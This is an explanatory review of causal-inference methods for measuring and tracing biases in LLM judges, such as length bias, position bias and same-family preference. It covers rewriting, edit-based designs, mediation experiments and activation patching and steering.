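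For several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the raw comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from flawed comparisons. One of the models had been designed to have less length bias than another, but its improvement was smaller on the new estimates than it had seemed. These findings agree with the results on length in *Play Favorites*.

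Rewriting an answer twice can measure how a judge responds to formatting, tone or length, any of which might mediate same-family preference. It cannot measure same-family preference itself, because one model writes both texts the method compares. For example, if GPT-4o rewrites a Qwen answer twice, neither rewrite is purely Qwen's work.

### Isolated effects of a feature

When a feature is hard to edit, an analyst can compare existing texts and adjust for everything else in them. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, divide a text into the feature of interest, a, and the rest of the text, r. The isolated effect of the feature is the average of:

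Y(a = 1, r) − Y(a = 0, r)

Y is the reader's response, and the average uses the same distribution of r for both terms. The natural effect instead lets the rest of the text vary with the feature as it normally does. If texts with jokes also tend to be optimistic, the natural effect of jokes includes some of the effect of optimism.

To estimate the isolated effect, the analyst gives more weight to texts that have the feature when the rest of the text makes the feature unlikely, and to texts that lack it when the rest makes it likely. After weighting, texts with and without the feature are similar in other respects. The estimator also uses a model that predicts the response, and the estimator is unbiased if either the weights or the model is correct.

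One advantage of using this approach with AI judges is that no trait of the reader can confound the comparison, because an AI judge responds only to its prompt. Human readers may differ in ways that affect their responses, so Lin and colleagues assume that readers are assigned to texts at random.

The difficulty is describing "the rest of the text" in a form that a statistical model can use. Any description leaves something out, and what it leaves out may affect both the feature and the response. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error:

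|Error| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ is the typical error of the prediction model, and ν grows as the weights become more extreme. C_Y expresses how much the omitted parts of the text would add to the prediction of the response, and C_D expresses how much they would add to the weights. The analyst can estimate σ and ν but has to make assumptions about C_Y and C_D. The estimate keeps its sign as long as C_Y × C_D is below |effect| / (σ × ν). Lin and colleagues call this threshold the robustness value. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value has the same purpose but is on a different scale.

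A more detailed description of the text usually reduces σ but increases ν. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.10 and half of the texts have the feature. If a crude description gives no clue to whether the feature is present, ν is 2, and with a σ of 0.5 the robustness value is 0.10. A detailed description might reduce σ to 0.4 but predict the feature with 95% certainty, which raises ν to about 4.6 and lowers the robustness value to about 0.05. The lower value does not necessarily mean a worse estimate, because the detailed description also omits less. But when the rest of the text almost determines the feature, few comparable texts lack it. Model family is likely to be such a feature, since prose style can reveal which model wrote an answer.

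Lin and colleagues first tested the method on Amazon reviews. They constructed artificial "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew the true effects. Their estimates got closer to these effects as they adjusted for more of the other categories.

A second test compared estimates from Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs with the result of a clinical trial. Most estimates had the right sign, but every 95% interval included both zero and the trial's result. With one of the best descriptions of the posts, the estimate would have kept its sign even if the description had omitted information as important as the drug names and body weights, so it was fairly robust to omitted text but not to sampling error. Neither test involved AI judges.

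### Edits that reveal a panel's shared biases

Edits can also help when a panel's scores alone cannot separate quality from the judges' shared preference for long answers, which is the problem that limited CARE. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves that this happens in a simple model where two independent factors, quality and a nuisance such as length, drive every score. Different combinations of the two factors produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so having the judges rate more answers does not help.

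The VoirDire method edits the length, formatting or style of some answers and records how each judge's score changes. It then removes part of the panel's scores along the directions in which edits move them most, and gives less weight to combinations of judges that respond strongly to the edits. In tests with panels of 11 or 20 small models, it did better than CARE and several simpler methods on 11 of 12 data sets. The largest gain was a 26.8% reduction in error on Yelp reviews.

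VoirDire cannot fix a bias that every judge shares to the same degree. Suppose every judge's score is quality plus half of length. Edits would correctly show that an extra unit of length adds half a point to every score. But higher quality also raises all the scores equally, so removing the direction in which they rise together would remove quality too. The analyst should instead measure each answer's length and subtract half of it from the score.

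The method also assumes that its edits leave quality unchanged. Shin and Sala check this with automatic tests. If a more concise version of an answer is better, the method will penalize judges for correctly preferring it.

### A predictor that failed as a cause

Zhang and Yang directly tested whether features that predict a difference between judges also cause it. Gemma 3 27B and its successor, Gemma 4 31B, scored the same research proposals, and the gap for each proposal is the older judge's score minus the newer judge's. The gaps were fairly consistent when the judges scored the proposals again (r = 0.81).

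A regression on length, year, field, human reviewers' scores and other observable features predicted 46% of the variance in the gap. Longer proposals did relatively better with the newer judge. From this regression alone, an analyst might well conclude that the newer judge rewards length.

Zhang and Yang selected the 24 proposals whose gaps were furthest from the average. A language model made two edited versions of each. One was cut to a median of 69% of the original length but kept the technical claims and numbers. The other stayed about the same length but lost its hedging and rhetorical emphasis. Both judges scored each original and edited version three times, for a total of 432 calls.

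| Edit | Change in the size of the gap (standard deviations) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter text | +0.02 | −0.15 to 0.21 |
| No hedging or rhetoric | +0.04 | −0.06 to 0.15 |

If length or rhetoric had produced the gaps, removing it should have narrowed them. The intervals exclude an average reduction of more than 0.15 standard deviations from shortening and more than 0.06 from removing rhetoric. Zhang and Yang summarize this as excluding effects beyond about 0.2. The regression result probably arose because longer proposals tend to contain more content, which the shortened versions kept.

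However, measuring the size of the gap without its sign may have hidden an effect of length. According to the regression, shortening a proposal should lower the newer judge's score relative to the older judge's. This would widen the gap where the older judge had given the higher score and narrow it where the newer judge had. If the 24 proposals were evenly split between the two cases, and shortening lowered the newer judge's relative score by 0.3 on every proposal, the average size of the gap would not change as long as no gap switched sign.

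The sample probably included both cases. In the wider pool, the older judge was more generous to weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations, and the newer judge was more generous to strong ones by 0.43. Averaging the signed changes would show whether effects cancelled out. The test is also exploratory and provides little evidence about proposals with ordinary gaps.

Zhang and Yang describe length and style as possible mediators, but neither fits the usual definition. Replacing one judge with another does not change the length of a proposal, so length could only be a modifier, a variable that determines how much difference the replacement makes. Length could be a mediator in a study of same-family preference, where the author changes.

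### Adding noise to make a judge uncertain

Testing whether uncertainty causes bias requires a way to change the uncertainty, and damaging the input is an obvious candidate. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to GPT-5-mini's inputs and tested whether its performance declined. They dropped words, swapped letters and introduced typing errors in text, and they added random amounts to the numbers in tables of data.

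Performance fell significantly on all four text data sets, which involved classifying the sentiment of reviews and financial news. It fell on only 49 of 138 classification tasks with tables (36%) and 5 of 21 tasks that required predicting a number (24%). Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that on the remaining tasks the model may rely on shortcuts or memorized associations instead of the data it is given. They propose using the test to reject unreliable judges before deployment.

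The experiment measured performance rather than uncertainty. A model can become less accurate without becoming less certain, so anyone using noise to manipulate uncertainty must first check that the noise changes it, for example by measuring the entropy of the judge's votes. The results for tables show that even a lot of noise may have no detectable effect on a model's output.

Noise also has side effects that especially complicate studies of self-preference. Typos make an answer worse, so a good judge should lower its score. They also make the text less predictable, which may remove the familiarity that led the judge to favour it. If same-family preference fell after researchers added typos, the cause could be greater uncertainty, lower familiarity or both.

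It would be better to add the noise to the question and leave both answers intact, so that they keep their style and familiarity while the judge becomes less sure what the user asked. The noise would have to be mild, because the judge may mistake a badly garbled question for a different request, which would change which answer is better.

### Why two experiments do not add up to mediation

Suppose one experiment estimates the average effect of group membership on a mediator, and another estimates the average effect of the mediator on the verdict. Multiplying the two generally does not give a valid estimate of the indirect effect. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) explain this in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, where they call the method the causal chain approach.

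In a hypothetical example, the mediator is answer length. On open-ended questions, the judge's own model family writes longer answers than other families, and the judge prefers longer answers. On factual questions, its family writes shorter answers, and the judge prefers shorter ones. Half of the questions are of each kind, and every effect has a magnitude of 1 in some unit.

| Questions | Effect of family on length | Effect of length on verdict | Indirect effect |
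|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Factual | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Each experiment would find an average effect of zero. A researcher would conclude that length plays no part, although it raises the verdict by 1 on every single question. The general rule, when each item's indirect effect is the product of its two effects, is:

Average indirect effect = (average effect on mediator × average effect of mediator) + covariance of the two effects across items

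Two separate experiments give only the first term. Here that term is 0 and the covariance is 1.

The causal-chain estimate, which multiplies the two average effects, can even have the wrong sign. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) gives a case in which group membership's average effect on the mediator and the mediator's average effect on the verdict are both +0.2, but the average indirect effect is −0.2. For example, suppose that on 30% of items, group membership raises the mediator by 1, and raising the mediator by 1 lowers the verdict by 1. On another 10%, both effects are −1. On the remaining 60%, group membership does not change the mediator, though raising the mediator by 1 would raise the verdict by 1. Multiplying the averages gives +0.04, but the true average indirect effect is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.2.

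An analyst who thinks to separate open-ended from factual questions can solve the first problem by multiplying within each type, but in practice nobody has a complete list of the ways items differ.

### The parallel design

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto propose designs that combine the two experiments more carefully. In the parallel design, researchers randomly divide the items into two sets. In the first set, they randomize only group membership and let the mediator take its natural value, which gives the total effect. In the second, they randomize both group membership and the mediator, which gives the direct effect with the mediator held fixed. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

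This works for the example with long and short answers. In the first set, same-family answers receive verdicts higher by 1. In the second set, researchers edit answers to a randomly chosen length, and family makes no difference to the verdicts. The indirect effect is therefore 1 − 0 = 1.

The design needs two assumptions beyond randomization. One is consistency: an item with a given value of the mediator must get the same verdict whether that value arose naturally or the researcher set it. For length, an answer edited to 200 words must get the same verdict as if its author had written 200 words. A rewriter that also corrects typos violates consistency, which is the problem of bundled changes again. Paraphrase baselines can detect such side effects, and double rewriting can sometimes cancel them.

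The other assumption is that group membership and the mediator do not interact on any item. The earlier worked example, with uncertainty as the mediator, violates this. The total effect was 0.11, and the direct effect was 0.10 when the judge was certain and 0 when it was uncertain. The estimates would therefore depend on an arbitrary design choice, the share of the second set on which researchers made the judge certain. If that share were half, the average direct effect would be 0.05 and the indirect effect would seem to be 0.06. If it were 80%, the figures would be 0.08 and 0.03.

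An interaction that averages to zero is harder to notice. Imai and colleagues construct a case in which the design gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1. To apply this to a judge, suppose that on half of the items it is certain about same-family answers and uncertain about the others, and it backs a same-family answer only if it is certain and an other-family answer only if it is uncertain. On the other half, it is uncertain about same-family answers and certain about the others, and it backs a same-family answer only if it is uncertain and an other-family answer only if it is certain. Every answer then wins in ordinary judging, so the total effect is zero, and so is the average direct effect. But if the judge had the same level of certainty about same-family answers as it has about other-family ones, every same-family answer would lose.

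Researchers can check for such interactions directly in an AI judge by running it on the same item under all four combinations of treatment and mediator, provided they can set the mediator. They cannot do this with human subjects, because they see each person under only one combination.

Imai and colleagues discuss a neuroscience experiment that closely parallels setting a mediator inside a judge. Magnetic pulses suppressed activity in part of the brain while people decided whether to accept offers of money. All the participants wore the same apparatus and did not know whether the pulses were real, which makes consistency more plausible. But the pulses affected responses to unfair offers more than responses to fair ones, so the assumption of no interaction probably failed.

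### The crossover design

The crossover design avoids the assumption about interactions by using each item twice:

1. Researchers present an item under one group condition, chosen at random, and record the mediator and the verdict.
2. They present it under the other condition, but set the mediator to the value they recorded in the first step.

When the first step uses an other-family author, the second step gives Y(1, M(0)), the verdict under same-family authorship with the mediator held at its other-family value. The indirect effect under same-family authorship is the average first-step verdict on same-family answers minus the average of Y(1, M(0)).

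In the hypothetical case where tables and summary lines caused the mediation formula to give wrong estimates, a crossover experiment would recover the true direct and indirect effects by measuring Y(1, M(0)) directly.

The design still requires consistency, and the first presentation must not affect the second. Clearing the judge's context between presentations prevents that effect. The table compares the designs, all of which assume that researchers can randomize group membership.

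| Design | What researchers set | Main further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Single experiment | Group only | No hidden common cause of mediator and verdict |
| Causal chain | Group in one experiment, mediator in another | Consistency; the two effects are unrelated across items |
| Parallel | Group in one set, group and mediator in the other | Consistency; no interaction on any item |
| Crossover | Group, then the opposite group with the first mediator value | Consistency; no carry-over |

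Imai and colleagues show how a crossover could improve a well-known study of job discrimination. In the original experiment, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés with typically white or African American names, which measured the effect of the name at qualifications they had chosen. The racial gap was larger for better-qualified applicants. Imai and colleagues suggest taking real résumés from African American applicants and changing only the names, which would measure the direct effect at these applicants' actual qualifications. Sending the two versions to different employers would avoid carry-over.

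A study of judges could do the same with real answers from other model families, changing only the stated author. Every feature of the text would keep its natural value, so the study would measure the part of the label's effect that doesn't go through those features, including any part that goes through the judge's uncertainty.

### When researchers can only nudge the mediator

Researchers can edit an answer to a chosen length, but no edit can set a judge's uncertainty to an exact value. For mediators like uncertainty, Imai and colleagues adapt both designs so that researchers only encourage a change in the mediator. Adding mild noise to the question would tend to raise the judge's uncertainty, and hinting at the correct answer would tend to lower it.

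Encouragement designs require two conditions instead of full control of the mediator. First, the encouragement must affect the verdict only through the mediator. A hint clearly violates this condition because it indicates which answer is better. Second, the encouragement must never move the mediator in the opposite direction from the one intended. Adding typos to an answer could violate this condition because an undecided judge might become certain that the version with typos is worse.

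Even when both conditions hold, the results apply only to items on which the encouragement works. For example, if mild noise makes a judge uncertain only about close comparisons, the experiment measures mediation only in those. With yes-or-no mediators and verdicts, the crossover version gives an exact indirect effect for the items on which the encouragement works, while the parallel version gives only a range. Interventions on a model's internal activations are meant to give more direct control.

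## Interventions on a judge's internal activations

Noise and hints can only nudge a judge's uncertainty, but if its weights are openly available, researchers can overwrite parts of its internal state while it runs.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The model computes the verdict from the final value of this total at the last token of the prompt.

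### Activation patching

Activation patching combines two runs of the same judge:

1. The researcher runs the judge on a prompt that labels an answer as another model's, and saves the activations of a chosen component, such as one attention head.
2. The researcher runs the judge on the same prompt with the label "your own answer", and saves the same component's activations.
3. The researcher runs the "other" prompt again, but replaces the component's activations with those from the "own" run. The later layers then process this altered state as usual.
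4. The researcher reads the probability that the judge votes for the answer and compares it with the unaltered run.

Suppose the vote probability is 0.48 with the "other" label and 0.60 with the "own" label, a total effect of 0.12. If copying the component's "own" state into the "other" run raises the probability to 0.57, the natural indirect effect through that component is 0.09. If copying its "other" state into the "own" run gives a probability, Y(1, M(0)), of 0.50, the natural direct effect is 0.02. The remaining 0.01 is an interaction.

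Researchers cannot observe Y(1, M(0)) in a person, but they can compute it in a model without the cross-world assumption. The crossover design's consistency assumption also holds automatically, because later layers receive the same numbers whether a component computed them or a researcher inserted them.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They measured the indirect effect through a neuron by keeping "nurse" in the text and setting the neuron to its value for "man", and the direct effect by changing the text to "man" while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse". *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026)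 describes activation patching as one of the foundational techniques for studying the internals of language models.

Researchers can also switch a component off (ablation). This measures a controlled direct effect because the component then has the same value for every item.

### Position and length bias in 41 judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, intervened on 41 open-weight judges. To find where the verdict forms, they replaced the residual stream at the last token with its state from a run that presented the two answers in the opposite order. In the median judge, this patch began to flip the verdict on most pairs when applied 58% of the way through the layers. When they applied the model's own output step to earlier layers, the verdict did not appear until 91% of the way through. These depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths on 8 to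 12 pairs per judge.

Switching off the most influential attention heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

Researchers studying length bias looked for a direction in the judge's residual stream (a weighted combination of the stream's numbers) that tracks answer length. Removing the part of each state along this direction changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Zero would mean no bias, so the removal slightly overcorrected.

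Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that 82% of the biased effect was indirect. In separate calculations, the contribution through feed-forward layers was 0.63 and through attention was 0.39. The two figures don't have to add up to 1, and they show only that the feed-forward contribution was larger.

The 82% figure helps explain why direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, works poorly. The method scores each component by what it adds directly to the output, so it misses any influence that passes through later components. Its ranking of components correlated only 0.31 with the ranking from switching them off.

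### Two meanings of "indirect effect"

In Mukherjee and Sitaram's study, a component acts directly if its output goes straight to the final verdict, and indirectly if later attention heads or feed-forward layers process that output first. In a study of group bias, by contrast, an indirect effect runs from group membership to the verdict through a variable such as uncertainty or familiarity.

The share of an effect that is indirect within the network can differ completely from the share mediated by the judge's uncertainty or the text's familiarity. Suppose an attention head detects the label "your own answer". It directly adds 0.02 to the judge's support for the answer, and a later feed-forward layer responds to the head by adding another 0.08. Within the network, 80% of the head's total effect of 0.10 is indirect. But if the label has not changed the judge's uncertainty or the text's familiarity,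 neither mediates any of that effect.

Conversely, a component's effect can be entirely direct in the network sense even when the label's effect is entirely mediated by the judge's certainty. This would happen if the label affected support only by making the judge more certain, and a component in the last layer converted that certainty into support.

The figures of 82%, 0.63 and 0.39 therefore show which parts of the network carry a bias, but not what those parts represent. A feed-forward layer might represent uncertainty, familiarity, authorship or a mixture of them. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced pathways for position and length bias, but their figure for self-preference, a win rate of 55.3%, comes from the judges' behaviour.

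### Finding and steering a bias direction

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of group membership, because two of its seven cues describe the answer's author. One puts "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before an answer, and the other adds a note about the author's social identity, such as "provided by a known extremist". The researchers added a positive and a negative version of each cue to answers to 4,500 questions, and had judges score the answers from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B gave the original answers an average score of 5.84. The "GPT-2" label lowered this by 0.38 and the negative identity note by 0.94, while the "GPT-4" label had almost no effect.

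They searched for each cue's direction in three open-weight judges as follows:

1. They kept only the answers whose score the cue had moved by at least 2 points in the expected direction.
2. They recorded the hidden state at the last token with and without the cue, and subtracted one from the other.
3. They summarized these differences as one direction, for example by taking the main axis along which they varied. Another method trained a classifier to separate original states from strongly displaced ones, and used the direction that separated them best.
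4. They added the direction to the judge's state for an original answer, or subtracted it from the state for an answer with the cue. This is called steering.

The table shows the effect of adding a direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations. Each figure is the distance, in points, between the score distributions before and after the addition.

| Negative cue | Cue added to the text | Steering with the cue's own direction | Steering with other cues' directions | Steering with a random direction |
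|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers disliked the answer | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| The author is an extremist | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| The claims lack citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| The answer is unreviewed AI output | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Subtracting the direction removed 52% to 62% of the shift for the three cues tested, and 45% to 54% on answers not used to find the direction. Having a language model rewrite the answer in neutral terms removed only 9% to 15% of the shift.

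Xu and colleagues chose the steering strength that produced the largest shift, as long as at least 93% of outputs were valid scores and the answers' ranking did not change too much. These figures therefore do not measure how much of a cue's normal effect depends on the direction. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to move scores, and leave mediation to a separate test.

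Subtracting the direction does not test mediation either, because it could restore the original average score even if the direction played no part in the cue's effect. If a cue lowered scores by 1.5 points through an unrelated route, any intervention that raised them by 1.5 would do the same. A mediation test would set the state's value along the direction to what it was without the cue, change nothing else, and measure how much of the drop disappeared.

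Xu and colleagues also used the directions to predict when a negative cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks they had not used to find the directions, a simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen degraded case as riskier than a randomly chosen fair one 82% of the time (guessing would give 50%). GPT-4o-mini, given only the text and no training for the task, reached 0.62.

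This test used new questions but reused the cues. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average effect of a negative cue ranged from −0.07 for an emotional tone to −1.56 for bad reviews, so a classifier that only recognized the type of cue would already do fairly well. A comparison with a classifier trained on the text would show how much the activations add.

### Artificial states, baselines and components

A patched model may be in a state that no real prompt would produce, because one component's activations come from a different run than the rest. This is partly unavoidable, since Y(1, M(0)) combines two conditions that never occur together. Steering and ablation can move a model much further from its normal states. In the table above, steering changed scores about twice as much as the cue did.

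Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, show how destructive ablation can be. They identified components that five judges use both to give ratings and to answer yes or no. Setting these components to zero made judgment collapse, but removing so many components might have ruined any ability, so they also removed random sets of the same size. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing random sets reduced accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 20%, while removing the judging components reduced it only to 48%. This suggests that the judging components are fairly specialized in that model. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell to 18% without the judging components and to 56% without random ones, so judgment and factual knowledge seem to share components there.

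A random direction is a weaker control for steering than the directions of other cues, because most directions in a model's activations have little effect on its output. In Xu and colleagues' data, steering with other cues' directions moved scores 72% to 91% as far as the actual cue did. Steering with the cue's own direction moved scores two to two and a half times further than that, so this direction contains something specific to the cue, but a large part of the steering effect is generic.

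The result of patching also depends on the comparison run. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the "own" label raised scores compared with no label, and the "other" label lowered them. Patching between "own" and unlabelled runs would trace the bonus, while patching between "own" and "other" runs would trace the bonus and the penalty together, though different components might carry the two effects. In GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that effects were strongest in the earliest layers when they replaced a profession with "man" or "woman", but were spread more evenly when they used "person" and measured the probability of "they". Researchers can address this dependence by repeating the analysis with several baselines and patching in both directions.

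The mediated share of an effect depends at least as much on the choice of component, so it is meaningful only if the component is named. In GPT-2, the neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, while the most important attention heads were in the middle layers. In the smallest standard model, ten of the 144 heads together had as large an effect as all 144. The residual stream at the last token of the last layer mediates 100% of every effect, because the model computes the verdict from it alone.

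Feldhus and colleagues note that different methods of searching for important components may select different parts of the same model. They repeated their search with a second method in two models and again found the shared judging components in the middle and late layers. They also found signs that larger models route judgment through several equivalent pathways, so switching off one may change little even if it normally carries much of the effect.

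### Directions that carry quality as well as bias

A direction estimated from biased verdicts may include more than bias. Xu and colleagues used only answers whose scores had moved by at least 2 points, so for a negative cue the differences in activations probably include whatever the judge computes before giving a low score for any reason. This would explain why other cues' directions worked so well.

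Xu and colleagues had people compare answers with and without the four cues in the table. The ratings were equivalent to within 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so people did not find the answers with cues worse. But a cue might still lower the judge's internal estimate of quality, and subtracting the bias direction would then raise the scores of bad answers too. Researchers could test this by planting errors in answers and checking whether the judge still penalizes them after the subtraction. They could also estimate a direction from the planted errors and compare it with the bias direction.

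In Mukherjee and Sitaram's study, removing the length direction eliminated the judge's preference for long answers but left its agreement with human labels unchanged. One possible reason is that length is sometimes a sign of quality, so removing the direction corrected some verdicts but made others wrong.

The best evidence of this problem concerns self-preference. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tested four steering vectors, and three reversed 97% of the verdicts in which a judge had wrongly favoured its own answer. Fine-tuning reversed 49%, and a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference reversed none. However, the vectors made by contrasting activations also reversed many verdicts in which the judge's own answer deserved to win. A vector that pushed the judge towards the other answer regardless of merit would produce both results, so the 97% does not show that the vectors isolated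 bias.

### An experiment linking uncertainty to a group effect

None of these interventions set a judge's uncertainty. An experiment that did so would first need a measure of uncertainty, and the judge's vote is a poor one. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on difficult items from LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. Keeping only the more confident verdicts did not raise agreement, which averaged 43.1% across all cut-offs.

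A probe, a small classifier trained to predict the human labels from a judge's activations, did much better. Its agreement averaged 82.2% when the researchers selected verdicts by the probe's confidence. But the judge may not use the information that the probe finds. Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge this and do not claim that the judges used it.

An experiment that avoids these problems could work as follows:

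1. Measure the judge's uncertainty before it sees any candidate answers, by the disagreement among its own repeated solutions to each question.
2. On half of the questions, find the direction in the judge's activations that best predicts this disagreement.
3. On other questions, check that moving the state along the direction makes votes more or less decisive without favouring either answer. Compare the result with random directions and with a direction for quality.
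4. Show the judge the same pairs of answers with one answer labelled "own" and then "other", and record the state's value along the uncertainty direction each time.
5. Run the "own" prompt again, with this value set to the one from the "other" run. Hold it there in all later layers as well, because they might otherwise reconstruct the original value.

The label should come after both answers. Standard language models process text from left to right, so their activations for the answers are then the same whichever label follows, and the label cannot change how familiar the text is.

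Step 5 gives Y(1, M(0)). If average support were 0.45 with the "other" label and 0.56 with the "own" label, as for the two groups in the earlier worked example, a result of 0.50 would mean that 0.06 of the effect is mediated by uncertainty. A result of 0.56 would mean that none of it is, provided the direction captures uncertainty well. A direction that captures only part of uncertainty could miss some of the mediated effect.

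Applying the method to unlabelled answers from different model families would be harder. The answers differ in length and wording, so their tokens do not line up, and researchers could patch only at shared positions such as the last token. Copying the whole state there would also transfer information about quality and familiarity. Changing the state only along the uncertainty direction would reduce this problem, provided that direction contains little information about quality or familiarity.
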